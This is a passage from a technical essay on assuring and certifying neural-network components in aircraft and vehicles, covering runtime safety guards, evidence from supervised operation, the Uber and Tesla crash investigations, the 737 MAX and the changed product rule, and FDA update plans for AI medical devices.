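Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the system and compared their networks with the tables at all of the roughly 39 million grid points. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65 percent of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77 percent in the vertical one, and stored entries supplied the right advice at the rest. They trained and tested on the same data, which is reasonable here because the network only has to memorise a known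 table, though it would normally be a serious mistake. The guarantee of perfect agreement applies only at the grid points, and an encounter that falls between grid points gets the advice for the nearest one. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the real system would have around 10,000 times as many states for each network.

An exact reference makes a network easy to guard but may also make it unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed here. They compressed the full tables with binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests and store identical branches only once. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to less than three, with exactly the same advice at every grid point and no machine learning. However, the diagrams keep only the final advice and drop the scores behind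 it, which the system needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

The reference can also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the *Reluplex* study on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one table. A safety net would reproduce these violations, so someone still has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

### Perception has no such table

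A camera has far too many possible inputs for this approach. The runway network's tiny image has 128 brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, compared with roughly 450 million situations in the ACAS Xu tables. Nobody has a list of right answers for the images, and most would show nothing recognisable.

How much a guard can check depends on the task:

| Learned function | What a monitor could compare it with | Possible backup |
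|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice | The original table | The original table |
| Steering on the runway | Satellite position and a surveyed map | Brakes or conventional steering |
| Understanding a radio instruction | Limits on what the aircraft can fly | Asking the controller to repeat it |
| Detecting a pedestrian | Radar or lidar echoes from something solid | Braking |

A monitor that had to confirm whether a pedestrian is present would itself have to recognise pedestrians, so it would be about as hard to verify as the network. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for detecting unfamiliar images are also machine-learned. They also examine two remedies from road vehicles. One replaces an uncertain value with the worst case. This works for road grip, since the car can assume ice, but a car that always assumed a pedestrian in its path would never move. The other enlarges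 the box that a network draws around a detected object so that the whole object is sure to fit inside, but this doesn't help if the network has missed a pedestrian.

A simple guard can do better if it only has to detect obstacles, without identifying them. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show that something solid is ahead, and the car can brake. Such a guard may stop for a drifting plastic bag, and it cannot predict that a person on the pavement is about to step into the road. It therefore catches only some of the network's dangerous errors, and it may miss far more than one in 10,000 of them.

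### Learned agents in the X-62A

Learned components have already flown a fast aircraft under conventional safety limits that restricted what they could do. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, trained agents controlled it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights included practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Pilots on board the X-62A could also switch the agents off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

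The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. This is close to the original purpose of Simplex, because a guard that stays the same lets engineers try new controllers quickly. But 21 flights without an accident show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 13% per flight. To judge the guard separately, engineers would need to know how often the limits stopped an agent and how often they should have.

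### Old aircraft or new

A guard suits a retrofit partly because the existing aircraft may already have trusted instruments, terrain maps and a certified autopilot that can serve as parts of the guard. Developers can also retrain the network without changing the guard, provided they check that the guard can still handle the new version's errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the guard's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that the controller acts only while the assumptions behind its safety argument hold. This allows a gradual approach, in which developers begin with narrow limits and widen them.

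A fail-stop autopilot, which shuts off when it detects a fault, is a poor backup if no pilot is there to take over. A car can often brake to a stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Without a pilot, the backup must therefore be able to choose a runway and land, as Garmin's Autoland does, and the monitor must switch to it while the aircraft still has enough fuel, height and working equipment to do so. A developer who adds a guard to an old aircraft may therefore have to replace much of the equipment that made reusing the aircraft attractive.

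The designer of a new aircraft can reserve space, power and a clear view for the monitor's own sensors. Engineers retrofitting an existing aircraft can also add sensors, but they must fit them around the structure and wiring and get each change approved. Neither approach provides a table of correct answers for camera images. Using separate sensors of different types gives developers good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but they still have to estimate how often the network and its monitor will fail together. They cannot measure that rate by flying if such failures are very rare.

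## Does supervised operation show that a system is safe without supervision?

Developers can also guard against a learned component's errors with a safety driver or pilot, who watches it and takes over when it goes wrong. This limits the harm while developers gather operating experience, which they may later cite as a reason to remove the person. The strength of that evidence depends on what they recorded and how many errors the person caught.

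### Four stages of authority

A developer can raise a component's authority in four stages. In shadow mode, the component computes what it would do from live sensor data, but its output goes only to a recorder while a person drives or flies. In the advice stage, the person sees the output and decides whether to follow it. In the third stage the component acts under supervision, and in the fourth it acts alone. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 follow a similar order.

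| Stage | What developers can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How often, and where, the component's choice differs from the person's | What would have happened if the component had acted |
| Advice | Whether people understand the advice and follow it | What they would have decided without it |
| Action under supervision | How the component handles the vehicle, and how often people intervene | What would have happened without the interventions |
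| Action alone | How often accidents happen | Failures too rare for the fleet to have met |

Shadow mode is an easy way to find rare situations. In a fleet that drives ten million miles a day, something that happens once in a million miles will happen about ten times a day. The car can save a recording whenever the network and the driver disagree. Someone then has to judge which of them was right, or whether the difference mattered, since two good drivers may also choose different lanes. If the driver and the network make the same mistake, the car doesn't save a recording.

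Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. For example, a network might point the car half a degree too far left if it were in control. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so every new image comes from there and the error looks trivial. If the network were steering at 30 metres per second, the car would drift a metre sideways in four seconds. The network would then have to steer from a position that may be rare in its training data.

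The advice stage has a different weakness. People who have seen the network's advice may simply accept it, so their agreement proves less than that of a driver who decided without knowing the network's choice.

### One crash in ten million miles

As with an automatic monitor, the supervised crash rate is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that supervisors miss. If supervisors catch 99% of dangerous errors, one crash per 10 million supervised miles means one dangerous error per 100,000 miles. Without supervisors, each of those errors would become a crash. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, US roads had one reported injury per 1.3 million miles.

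The same crash record is compatible with the component making one error per million miles if supervisors catch 90% of its errors, or one per 10,000 miles if they catch 99.9%. Better supervisors therefore make the record less informative about the component. More supervised miles don't help, because under the 3/*p* rule they tighten the limit only on the crash rate with supervision.

The share of errors that supervisors catch can also change. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles about every eight years, and it is hard to stay ready for that long. If the system's errors become ten times rarer, but drivers relax and catch 90% of them instead of 99%, the supervised crash rate stays the same.

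Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Suppose a car makes 1,000 dangerous errors, of which 900 develop slowly and 100 are sudden. If supervisors miss one in 1,000 of the slow errors and one in ten of the sudden ones, there will be about 11 crashes, nearly all from sudden errors. Developers who eliminate the sudden errors will cut crashes from 11 to about one, but a car without a supervisor would still make the other 900 errors.

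### Replaying the interventions

Developers try to estimate the crash rate without supervision from the interventions. When a supervisor takes over, the vehicle stores what its sensors recorded. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, remove the supervisor's action, and see whether the vehicle crashes with the software still driving. If a fleet has one real crash and 20,000 interventions in ten million miles, and 99 of the replays end in a crash, engineers estimate that there would have been 100 crashes without supervision, or one per 100,000 miles.

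Most interventions prevent nothing serious, so even a small simulation error matters. If the simulator turned just 0.5% of the harmless cases into crashes, it would add about 100 and double the estimate. Errors that hide crashes are more worrying. Once the simulated car continues on its own path, engineers must assume how other road users would respond. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, some of the 99 crashes will disappear from the estimate. The simulator must also generate camera images from places where the real car never went, and the network may treat them differently from real images.

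Some of the evidence is never simulated. A careful supervisor may take over before the software does anything wrong, so it is unknown whether it would have. Some errors prompt no intervention because, by luck, nobody was in the way. Drivers also choose where to use the system. If they switch it off for the hardest 5% of their miles, and half of its errors would have happened there, the estimated error rate per mile will be only slightly more than half the true rate over all their miles.

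A developer could instead plant errors in a driving simulator and measure what fraction the supervisors catch. If they caught all of 300 planted errors, that would support a catch rate above 99% with 95% confidence. But volunteers who know they are in an experiment will probably pay more attention than commuters who have used the system for over a year.

### Nineteen minutes in Tempe

Laboratory research since the 1940s has found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. The best-known case on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was hit by a Volvo that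 Uber had modified to test its own automated driving system. NTSB investigators found that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, according to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019).

Uber's self-driving system detected Elaine Herzberg six seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 miles per hour, according to Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The car was then about 115 metres from her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 55 metres to stop, though at night a driver might have seen her later than the sensors did.

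The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each new label made the software treat her as a new object and drop the record of her movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. The software did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. To avoid erratic manoeuvres, Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control and relied on the operator instead. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, the operator intervened less than a second before the crash and braked only after it.

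IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that investigators thought this braking would probably have saved Herzberg's life. In testimony drafted for the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

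Developers usually train software to classify objects, but Uber's engineers chose to disable both kinds of emergency braking. The case matters for any retrofit because the Volvo came with a working safety function, which Uber disabled when it added autonomy. Any evidence Volvo had about how well its cars avoid pedestrians no longer applied to this car.

### What US regulators found at Tesla

One crash cannot show how often supervisors fail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has examined many crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Autopilot, the older system, combines cruise control with automatic steering and uses neural networks to interpret camera images.

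For NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these frontal crashes, the data let investigators work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
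| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers thus had at least five seconds to react. In 135 incidents where investigators could establish what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's driver-engagement checks, so the checks measured attention poorly. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it paired a weak driver-engagement system with permissive automation.

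NHTSA's figures cover only crashes, not the cases in which a driver saw the hazard and braked in time, so they cannot show whether drivers catch 90% of errors or 99.9%. Supervision also causes some crashes that would not happen in a car with no driver. In 111 of the 956 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while cruise control kept the car moving.

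Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. The business news site Quartz reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in 2024 into whether the change worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

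Two later investigations concern Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which cars were said to have run red lights, entered opposing lanes or broken other traffic laws. Some drivers apparently had little notice or chance to intervene. NHTSA therefore asks whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", which even perfect attention might not prevent. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that in December the agency counted 62 complaints.

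Finding all such events is slow. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand because keyword searches returned too many irrelevant ones, according to a letter from the agency (NHTSA, 2026). Counting dangerous errors, rather than crashes, is a similar task.

The other investigation concerns crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, when Tesla's software should detect that the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those that investigators reviewed, the warning came immediately before the crash or not at all. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting. In March 2026, the agency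 upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

An open investigation is not a finding of a defect. The same caution applies to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson's (2026) November report on federal crash filings. "Engaged" does not mean that the system caused the crash, and the published records are redacted.

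Tesla has long claimed that FSD is much safer than human driving. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. But even flawless statistics would measure the safety of the car and its driver together. This limitation became more important in September 2026, when Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

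### One pilot asleep

On an airliner, two pilots supervise the automation and each other. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, a concept called extended minimum-crew operations. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, examines whether this could be as safe as having both pilots on duty. Current airliners use conventional automation, but the findings matter for any system that relies on a human backup.

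The research used published studies, interviews, a large survey and two experiments in airliner simulators. In the experimental procedure, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including 15 minutes after waking when that pilot was not allowed to act or help with decisions, because people think less clearly just after sleep.

In the first experiment, which used an A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. This favours the proposal, but there were few participants. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again, and the pilots left alone reported being bored. The second experiment used an A350 simulator and included a medical emergency in the cabin. One pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot came back.

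Most participants in the second experiment struggled to keep to the 15-minute rule. Rutten and colleagues also cite research in which the after-effects of sleep lasted up to 35 minutes. A pilot who has to be woken cannot help with an error that becomes dangerous in seconds, so the pilot who is awake, or the automation, has to handle it alone.

The pilot who is awake could still fall ill. In an earlier simulation study, fellow pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor system that could detect illness as reliably as a fellow pilot, and no general replacement for the way two pilots check each other's decisions. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety.

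The study does not show that the proposal is dangerous, because manufacturers had not given the researchers enough detail to assess the systems they plan to add. EASA limits its own conclusion to current cockpit designs and wants the benefit of new technology demonstrated in normal two-pilot flights first. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

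EASA's plan is sensible, but two-pilot flights can supply only some of the evidence. They can show how often an illness detector raises a false alarm, because the second pilot can confirm that nothing is wrong. They will include very few real cases of sudden illness, and even those will not show how the automation copes until a sleeping pilot returns to the cockpit.

### What supervised stages can settle

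Supervision is still a good way to begin. At one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, there would be about 100 crashes in ten million miles without supervisors and one with them. Developers could also study the 99 errors that supervisors caught, as long as those errors were recorded. Shadow mode adds almost no risk and can expose a network to more unusual situations in a week than a small test fleet would encounter in years.

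A supervised record can provide much stronger evidence that a system is not ready to operate alone than that it is ready. If supervisors have to prevent an obvious crash every few thousand miles, that record is enough to conclude that the car cannot drive alone. Supervised operation can also show whether the component handles ordinary traffic or routine flights competently, which conditions it handles poorly, and whether people understand what it is doing.

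Supervised operation can support a claim about rare errors if developers count every dangerous error, including those that did no harm. Three million miles without a dangerous error, corrected or not, would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, at least in the conditions in which people used the system. But this holds only if somebody would have recognised such errors when they did no harm, and if supervisors did not prevent them by taking over early.

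Supervised miles cannot show what the component would have done if a person had not taken over. On a closed track with dummy pedestrians, the supervisor can let an error continue without intervening, but only in situations that the track can reproduce. In an aircraft, a test crew can do the same at a safe height but not a few metres above the runway, where there is the least time to recover from a wrong command.

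## What must be proved again when an approved design changes?

Developers who find errors under supervision will want to correct them, and every correction changes a design that a regulator may already have approved. Regulators rarely ask for the whole proof again. Instead, they examine how the new design differs from the approved one. This saves much work when engineers can tell what a change affects, as they usually can when they strengthen a bracket. Determining the effects is harder for software that can move the flight controls, and harder still for a retrained neural network.

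### Three ways to examine a difference

In US aviation, the changed product rule determines which requirements a modified aircraft must meet, whether the manufacturer or an outside company makes the change. Under eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the requirements in force on the application date. The applicant may use an older version of a requirement in three cases:

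- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question;
- meeting the newest version would add little safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. If a change is so extensive that the applicant has to show compliance almost from scratch, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

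The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was necessary because small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original aircraft. The FAA must therefore consider each change together with earlier ones, but applicants evaluate only the change and its effects.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar comparison for many medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A manufacturer that later modifies its own device makes the first judgement on whether it needs a new clearance.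 It needs one only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or greatly alters the intended use.

Operators of US nuclear plants also judge their own changes first. Under 10 CFR 50.59, they can modify a plant without prior approval unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that engineers have already analysed. Another is a possible malfunction with a result nobody has analysed. That criterion matters when software replaces older controls, because one software fault could disable several channels that used to fail separately. An operator installing a neural network would have to predict the new ways it could fail.

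### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a derivative of the previous 737. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which made the control column feel too light as the nose rose close to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was a conventional control law written by engineers, with no learned components.

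Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. Boeing later extended the function to low speeds, where the g-force is normal and the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. One angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS by itself. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the limit on each stabiliser movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

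The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. One good sensor might meet the probability limit for major failures. Classifying the activation as catastrophic would have made the limit 10,000 times stricter and required that no single failure could cause it.

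The classification depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond immediately to heavy control forces by adjusting the stabiliser. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation left out the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. Airline pilots had even less information, because MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification.

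On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric switches, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to counter with the elevator. The aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, as did Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

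The table lists the main changes that the FAA (2020) required before the aircraft could return to service.

| Feature | At the time of the accidents | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The computer uses both sensors and guards against a false reading |
| Repetition | MCAS could act again after each pilot correction | It acts once for each high-angle event |
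| Authority | Repeated movements could add up | It stops while the pilots still have enough elevator control |
| Sensor disagreement alert | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator | Works on every aircraft |
| Pilot response | Safe flight depended on a timely response | Safe flight must not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure |

The FAA's staff spent more than 60,000 hours on this review. Reviewing corrections to an aircraft after certification can therefore take a regulator far more time than a thorough review of one function would have taken at the start.

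### Method and execution

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, so the method itself was partly at fault. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected them, so Boeing did not have to examine them. But a faulty sensor, which could set off false warnings on the older aircraft, could also push the nose down on the MAX. Members of the review recommended that applicants also examine the areas *affecting* a change.

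The rule also let Boeing keep an older crew-alerting system that met only parts of the latest requirement. FAA guidance on when an aircraft needs a new type certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the crew's role as substantial. The basic layout of the 737's computer systems dated from the 1960s, and nobody had criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety practice.

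In other cases, Boeing did not use the method properly. It did not keep its assessments up to date with the design, and it gave the FAA information about MCAS in fragments. The review team believed that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if it had known all the details, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment used by the crew. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training.

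Following the rule more carefully would probably have revealed that MCAS no longer fit its hazard classification, and properly examining how MCAS could fail would have led engineers to its reliance on a single sensor. But engineers who obeyed the rule could still have missed the sensor if they had started from the list of changed and affected parts. Relying on a single sensor and an untested assumption about pilots would also have been dangerous in a new aircraft, so the accidents are not evidence against every retrofit.

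### The reform so far

A US law of December 2020 required the FAA to review how it decides which rules apply to changed aircraft. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposed new definitions and examples. The committee lists switching from crewed to autonomous operation and reducing the minimum crew among the changes that could invalidate the assumptions used for certification.

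For small aeroplanes, the committee classifies automatic landing as a significant change but emergency automatic landing as not significant, because the emergency version is used only when the pilot is incapacitated. Installing an ordinary autopilot is usually not significant either. If the FAA adopts this approach, a retrofit that begins as an aid to the pilot might count as not significant. Removing the pilot later could mean re-examining the aircraft's original assumptions, even if the software had not changed.

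The proposed definition of an affected area includes pilot workload and any part of the aircraft whose existing proof of compliance the change invalidates. It would cover the MAX's sensors only if someone noticed that their failures had become more dangerous, and a definition cannot guarantee that someone will.

None of this was binding yet in August 2026. The rule still referred only to the change and the areas it affects, and the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) was still the guidance in use.

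The committee also warned that many significant changes are too large to finish before the application expires. An application to change an airliner lasts five years, and one for a smaller aeroplane such as the Caravan lasts three. An applicant who takes longer must choose a later application date and meet the requirements in force on that date. Retrofits that take as long as Reliable Robotics' could therefore lose some of the stability that makes an agreed certification basis valuable.

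### Chains of medical devices

Comparing each new device with the previous one, its predicate, can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a regulator accepts each new cancer detector if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first detector finds 95% of cancers, the tenth successor could find only 75%, even though each one passed its comparison. The FDA has no general two-point allowance, but any tolerance can accumulate like this. Devices' purpose and technology can drift too.

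Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced the chains of earlier devices, called predicates, behind the AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the AI devices were compared directly with devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. A predicate without AI can establish a device's purpose and expected performance, but it provides no evidence about how a neural network fails. Manufacturers may have supplied that evidence separately, since the FDA can ask for performance data. The study gives reason for concern about the comparisons, but it did not measure harm to patients.

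Recall records are closer to evidence of harm. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such predicates were roughly six times as likely as comparable devices to have a recall of this class. Some of this difference may exist because certain types of device are riskier, rather than because devices inherited faults from their predicates. The study also covered devices of all kinds, most of them without AI.

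*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. These figures suggest that many problems appear only in use, but they cannot show how many a different approval route would have caught. A recall may concern a labelling error or a fault in ordinary software, and devices without recalls may just be used less.

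### Why retraining is different

Developers who retrain a neural network cannot limit retesting to the functions that depend on the change, as engineers can when they change a few lines of conventional software.

The effect of retraining can be written as a sum. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for an image *x*, and let Δ*w*ᵢ be the small change that retraining makes to weight number *i*. The output then changes by approximately

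Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ Σ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ᵢ) · Δ*w*ᵢ,

where each term multiplies the change in a weight by how strongly the output depends on that weight. Most images share many of the same weights, so the sum is rarely exactly zero. If developers add pictures of snow-covered runways to the training data, the angle that the network reports on a dry runway in July can change as well.

That change is usually tiny, but it can reverse the result when the network scores two answers, such as runway and taxiway, almost equally. Developers do not know in advance which images will produce such close scores. Under the changed product rule, the area affected by retraining could therefore be everything the network does in all its intended operating conditions.

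Developers can limit how much they must prove again by leaving the old network untouched, training a second one for snow, and writing a conventional program that chooses between them. The old evidence would then still apply whenever the program chooses the old network. But the program could choose the wrong network, which is a new source of failure, and a developer who adds a network for each new condition soon has many to maintain.

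### Approving a change before it happens

The FDA can approve certain updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan. To see how they work, consider a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans so that a radiologist can read urgent scans first.

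1. **Planned changes.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make. Here, it will retrain the network on scans from two more makes of scanner. The program's purpose and its patients stay the same.
2. **Test protocol.** The company describes how it will collect and label data, retrain the network, test the new version and release it. It promises to keep the test scans out of training. It also sets a limit: at 95% confidence, the new version must not find over two percentage points fewer bleeds than the version that the FDA cleared. The limit applies to all bleeds together and to small bleeds separately, and the company sets a similar one for false alarms.
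3. **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. It notes that retraining could make the program worse on older scanners, and explains which tests would reveal this.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 scans with bleeds. The cleared version detects 920 of them and the retrained version detects 935. The retrained version detects 40 that the cleared version missed, but misses 25 that the cleared version detected. Its estimated improvement is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.1, so it passes the overall test.

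However, 50 of the scans show small bleeds. The old version found 40 of these, and the retrained version finds only 34. It fails this part of the test, so the plan does not allow the company to release it. The company can retrain it again or apply for a new clearance.

Even an equally good version would have trouble passing with 50 scans. If the two versions disagreed on 12% of small bleeds, with as many newly caught as newly missed, the company would need about 1,150 such scans to rule out a loss of two points. A plan that checks many small groups of patients can therefore require far more test data than the original clearance did.

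Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsatisfactory version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64%. The plan must therefore limit how often the company can reuse its test scans. It should also require the company to compare every version with the one that the FDA cleared, since comparing each version only with the last would allow the gradual decline to recur. US law similarly requires a manufacturer that uses this program as a predicate for a later device to compare that device with the cleared version, not with one updated under the plan.

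In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA authorised Caption Health's software for guiding users through a heart ultrasound, together with such a plan for later modifications. By 2026, only a small minority of authorised AI devices had plans. The FDA's public summaries show that a device has a plan, but no public register lists the updates companies have made under one. There is good evidence that manufacturers can get these plans authorised, but very little about whether the updated devices perform better or worse in use.

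### New versions in aircraft

The FAA's position that each new version of a learned component must go through safety assurance is partly compatible with the FDA's, though it sounds stricter. A manufacturer with an FDA plan also has to test each version, but the FDA has already agreed to the test and does not review the result before release. The FAA has not settled how much evidence an aircraft update needs or who must check it. It wants methods for revisions that are "sufficient and proportional", which could include a protocol agreed in advance.

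Such a protocol would suit a network whose errors have minor effects. It would suit steering on a runway without a pilot much less, because a test on thousands of images cannot reveal an error that occurs once in a billion hours. The radiologist in the example also reads every scan eventually, so a bleed the network misses may be diagnosed late rather than not at all, whereas an aircraft a few metres above the ground has no time for a second check.

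Assurance can also lapse when the network itself hasn't changed. If an airport installs new runway lights, the images the network receives change, and the FAA expects the developer to handle this through the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, as with conventional equipment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), based on a review of standards and on expert interviews, found that practical guidance for systems in service is still vague or leaves the matter to developers and operators. It proposes monitoring for such drift and overseeing retraining, but its framework is conceptual. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, similarly argue that certification for air traffic systems must become continuous instead of a one-time event. Regulators would then need staff to examine updates for as long as the system is in use, which would be expensive under either proposal.

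### The first update of a new design

Once a clean-sheet aircraft receives its type certificate, it is an approved design, and the changed product rule applies to it as it does to a Caravan. Its designers can prepare by recording every assumption about the ground supervisor, keeping the test data for each learned component and limiting the connections through which one change can affect other systems. But if they use learned components throughout the aircraft, one round of retraining could affect more of the safety argument than it would in a retrofit with a single learned part.

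The designers also own all the data, which an outside company modifying someone else's aircraft may lack. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on this advantage. Boeing had designed the original 737, every later version and MCAS, but it still did not connect MCAS's growing authority with the failure of an old sensor.

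## What does designing the whole system anew make easier to prove?

The 737 MAX suggests that the case for a clean-sheet design depends more on when engineers make their assumptions than on who owns the data. If nobody on board will be able to fly the aircraft, engineers must decide before designing it which machine, or which person on the ground, will handle each emergency.

### Four easier claims

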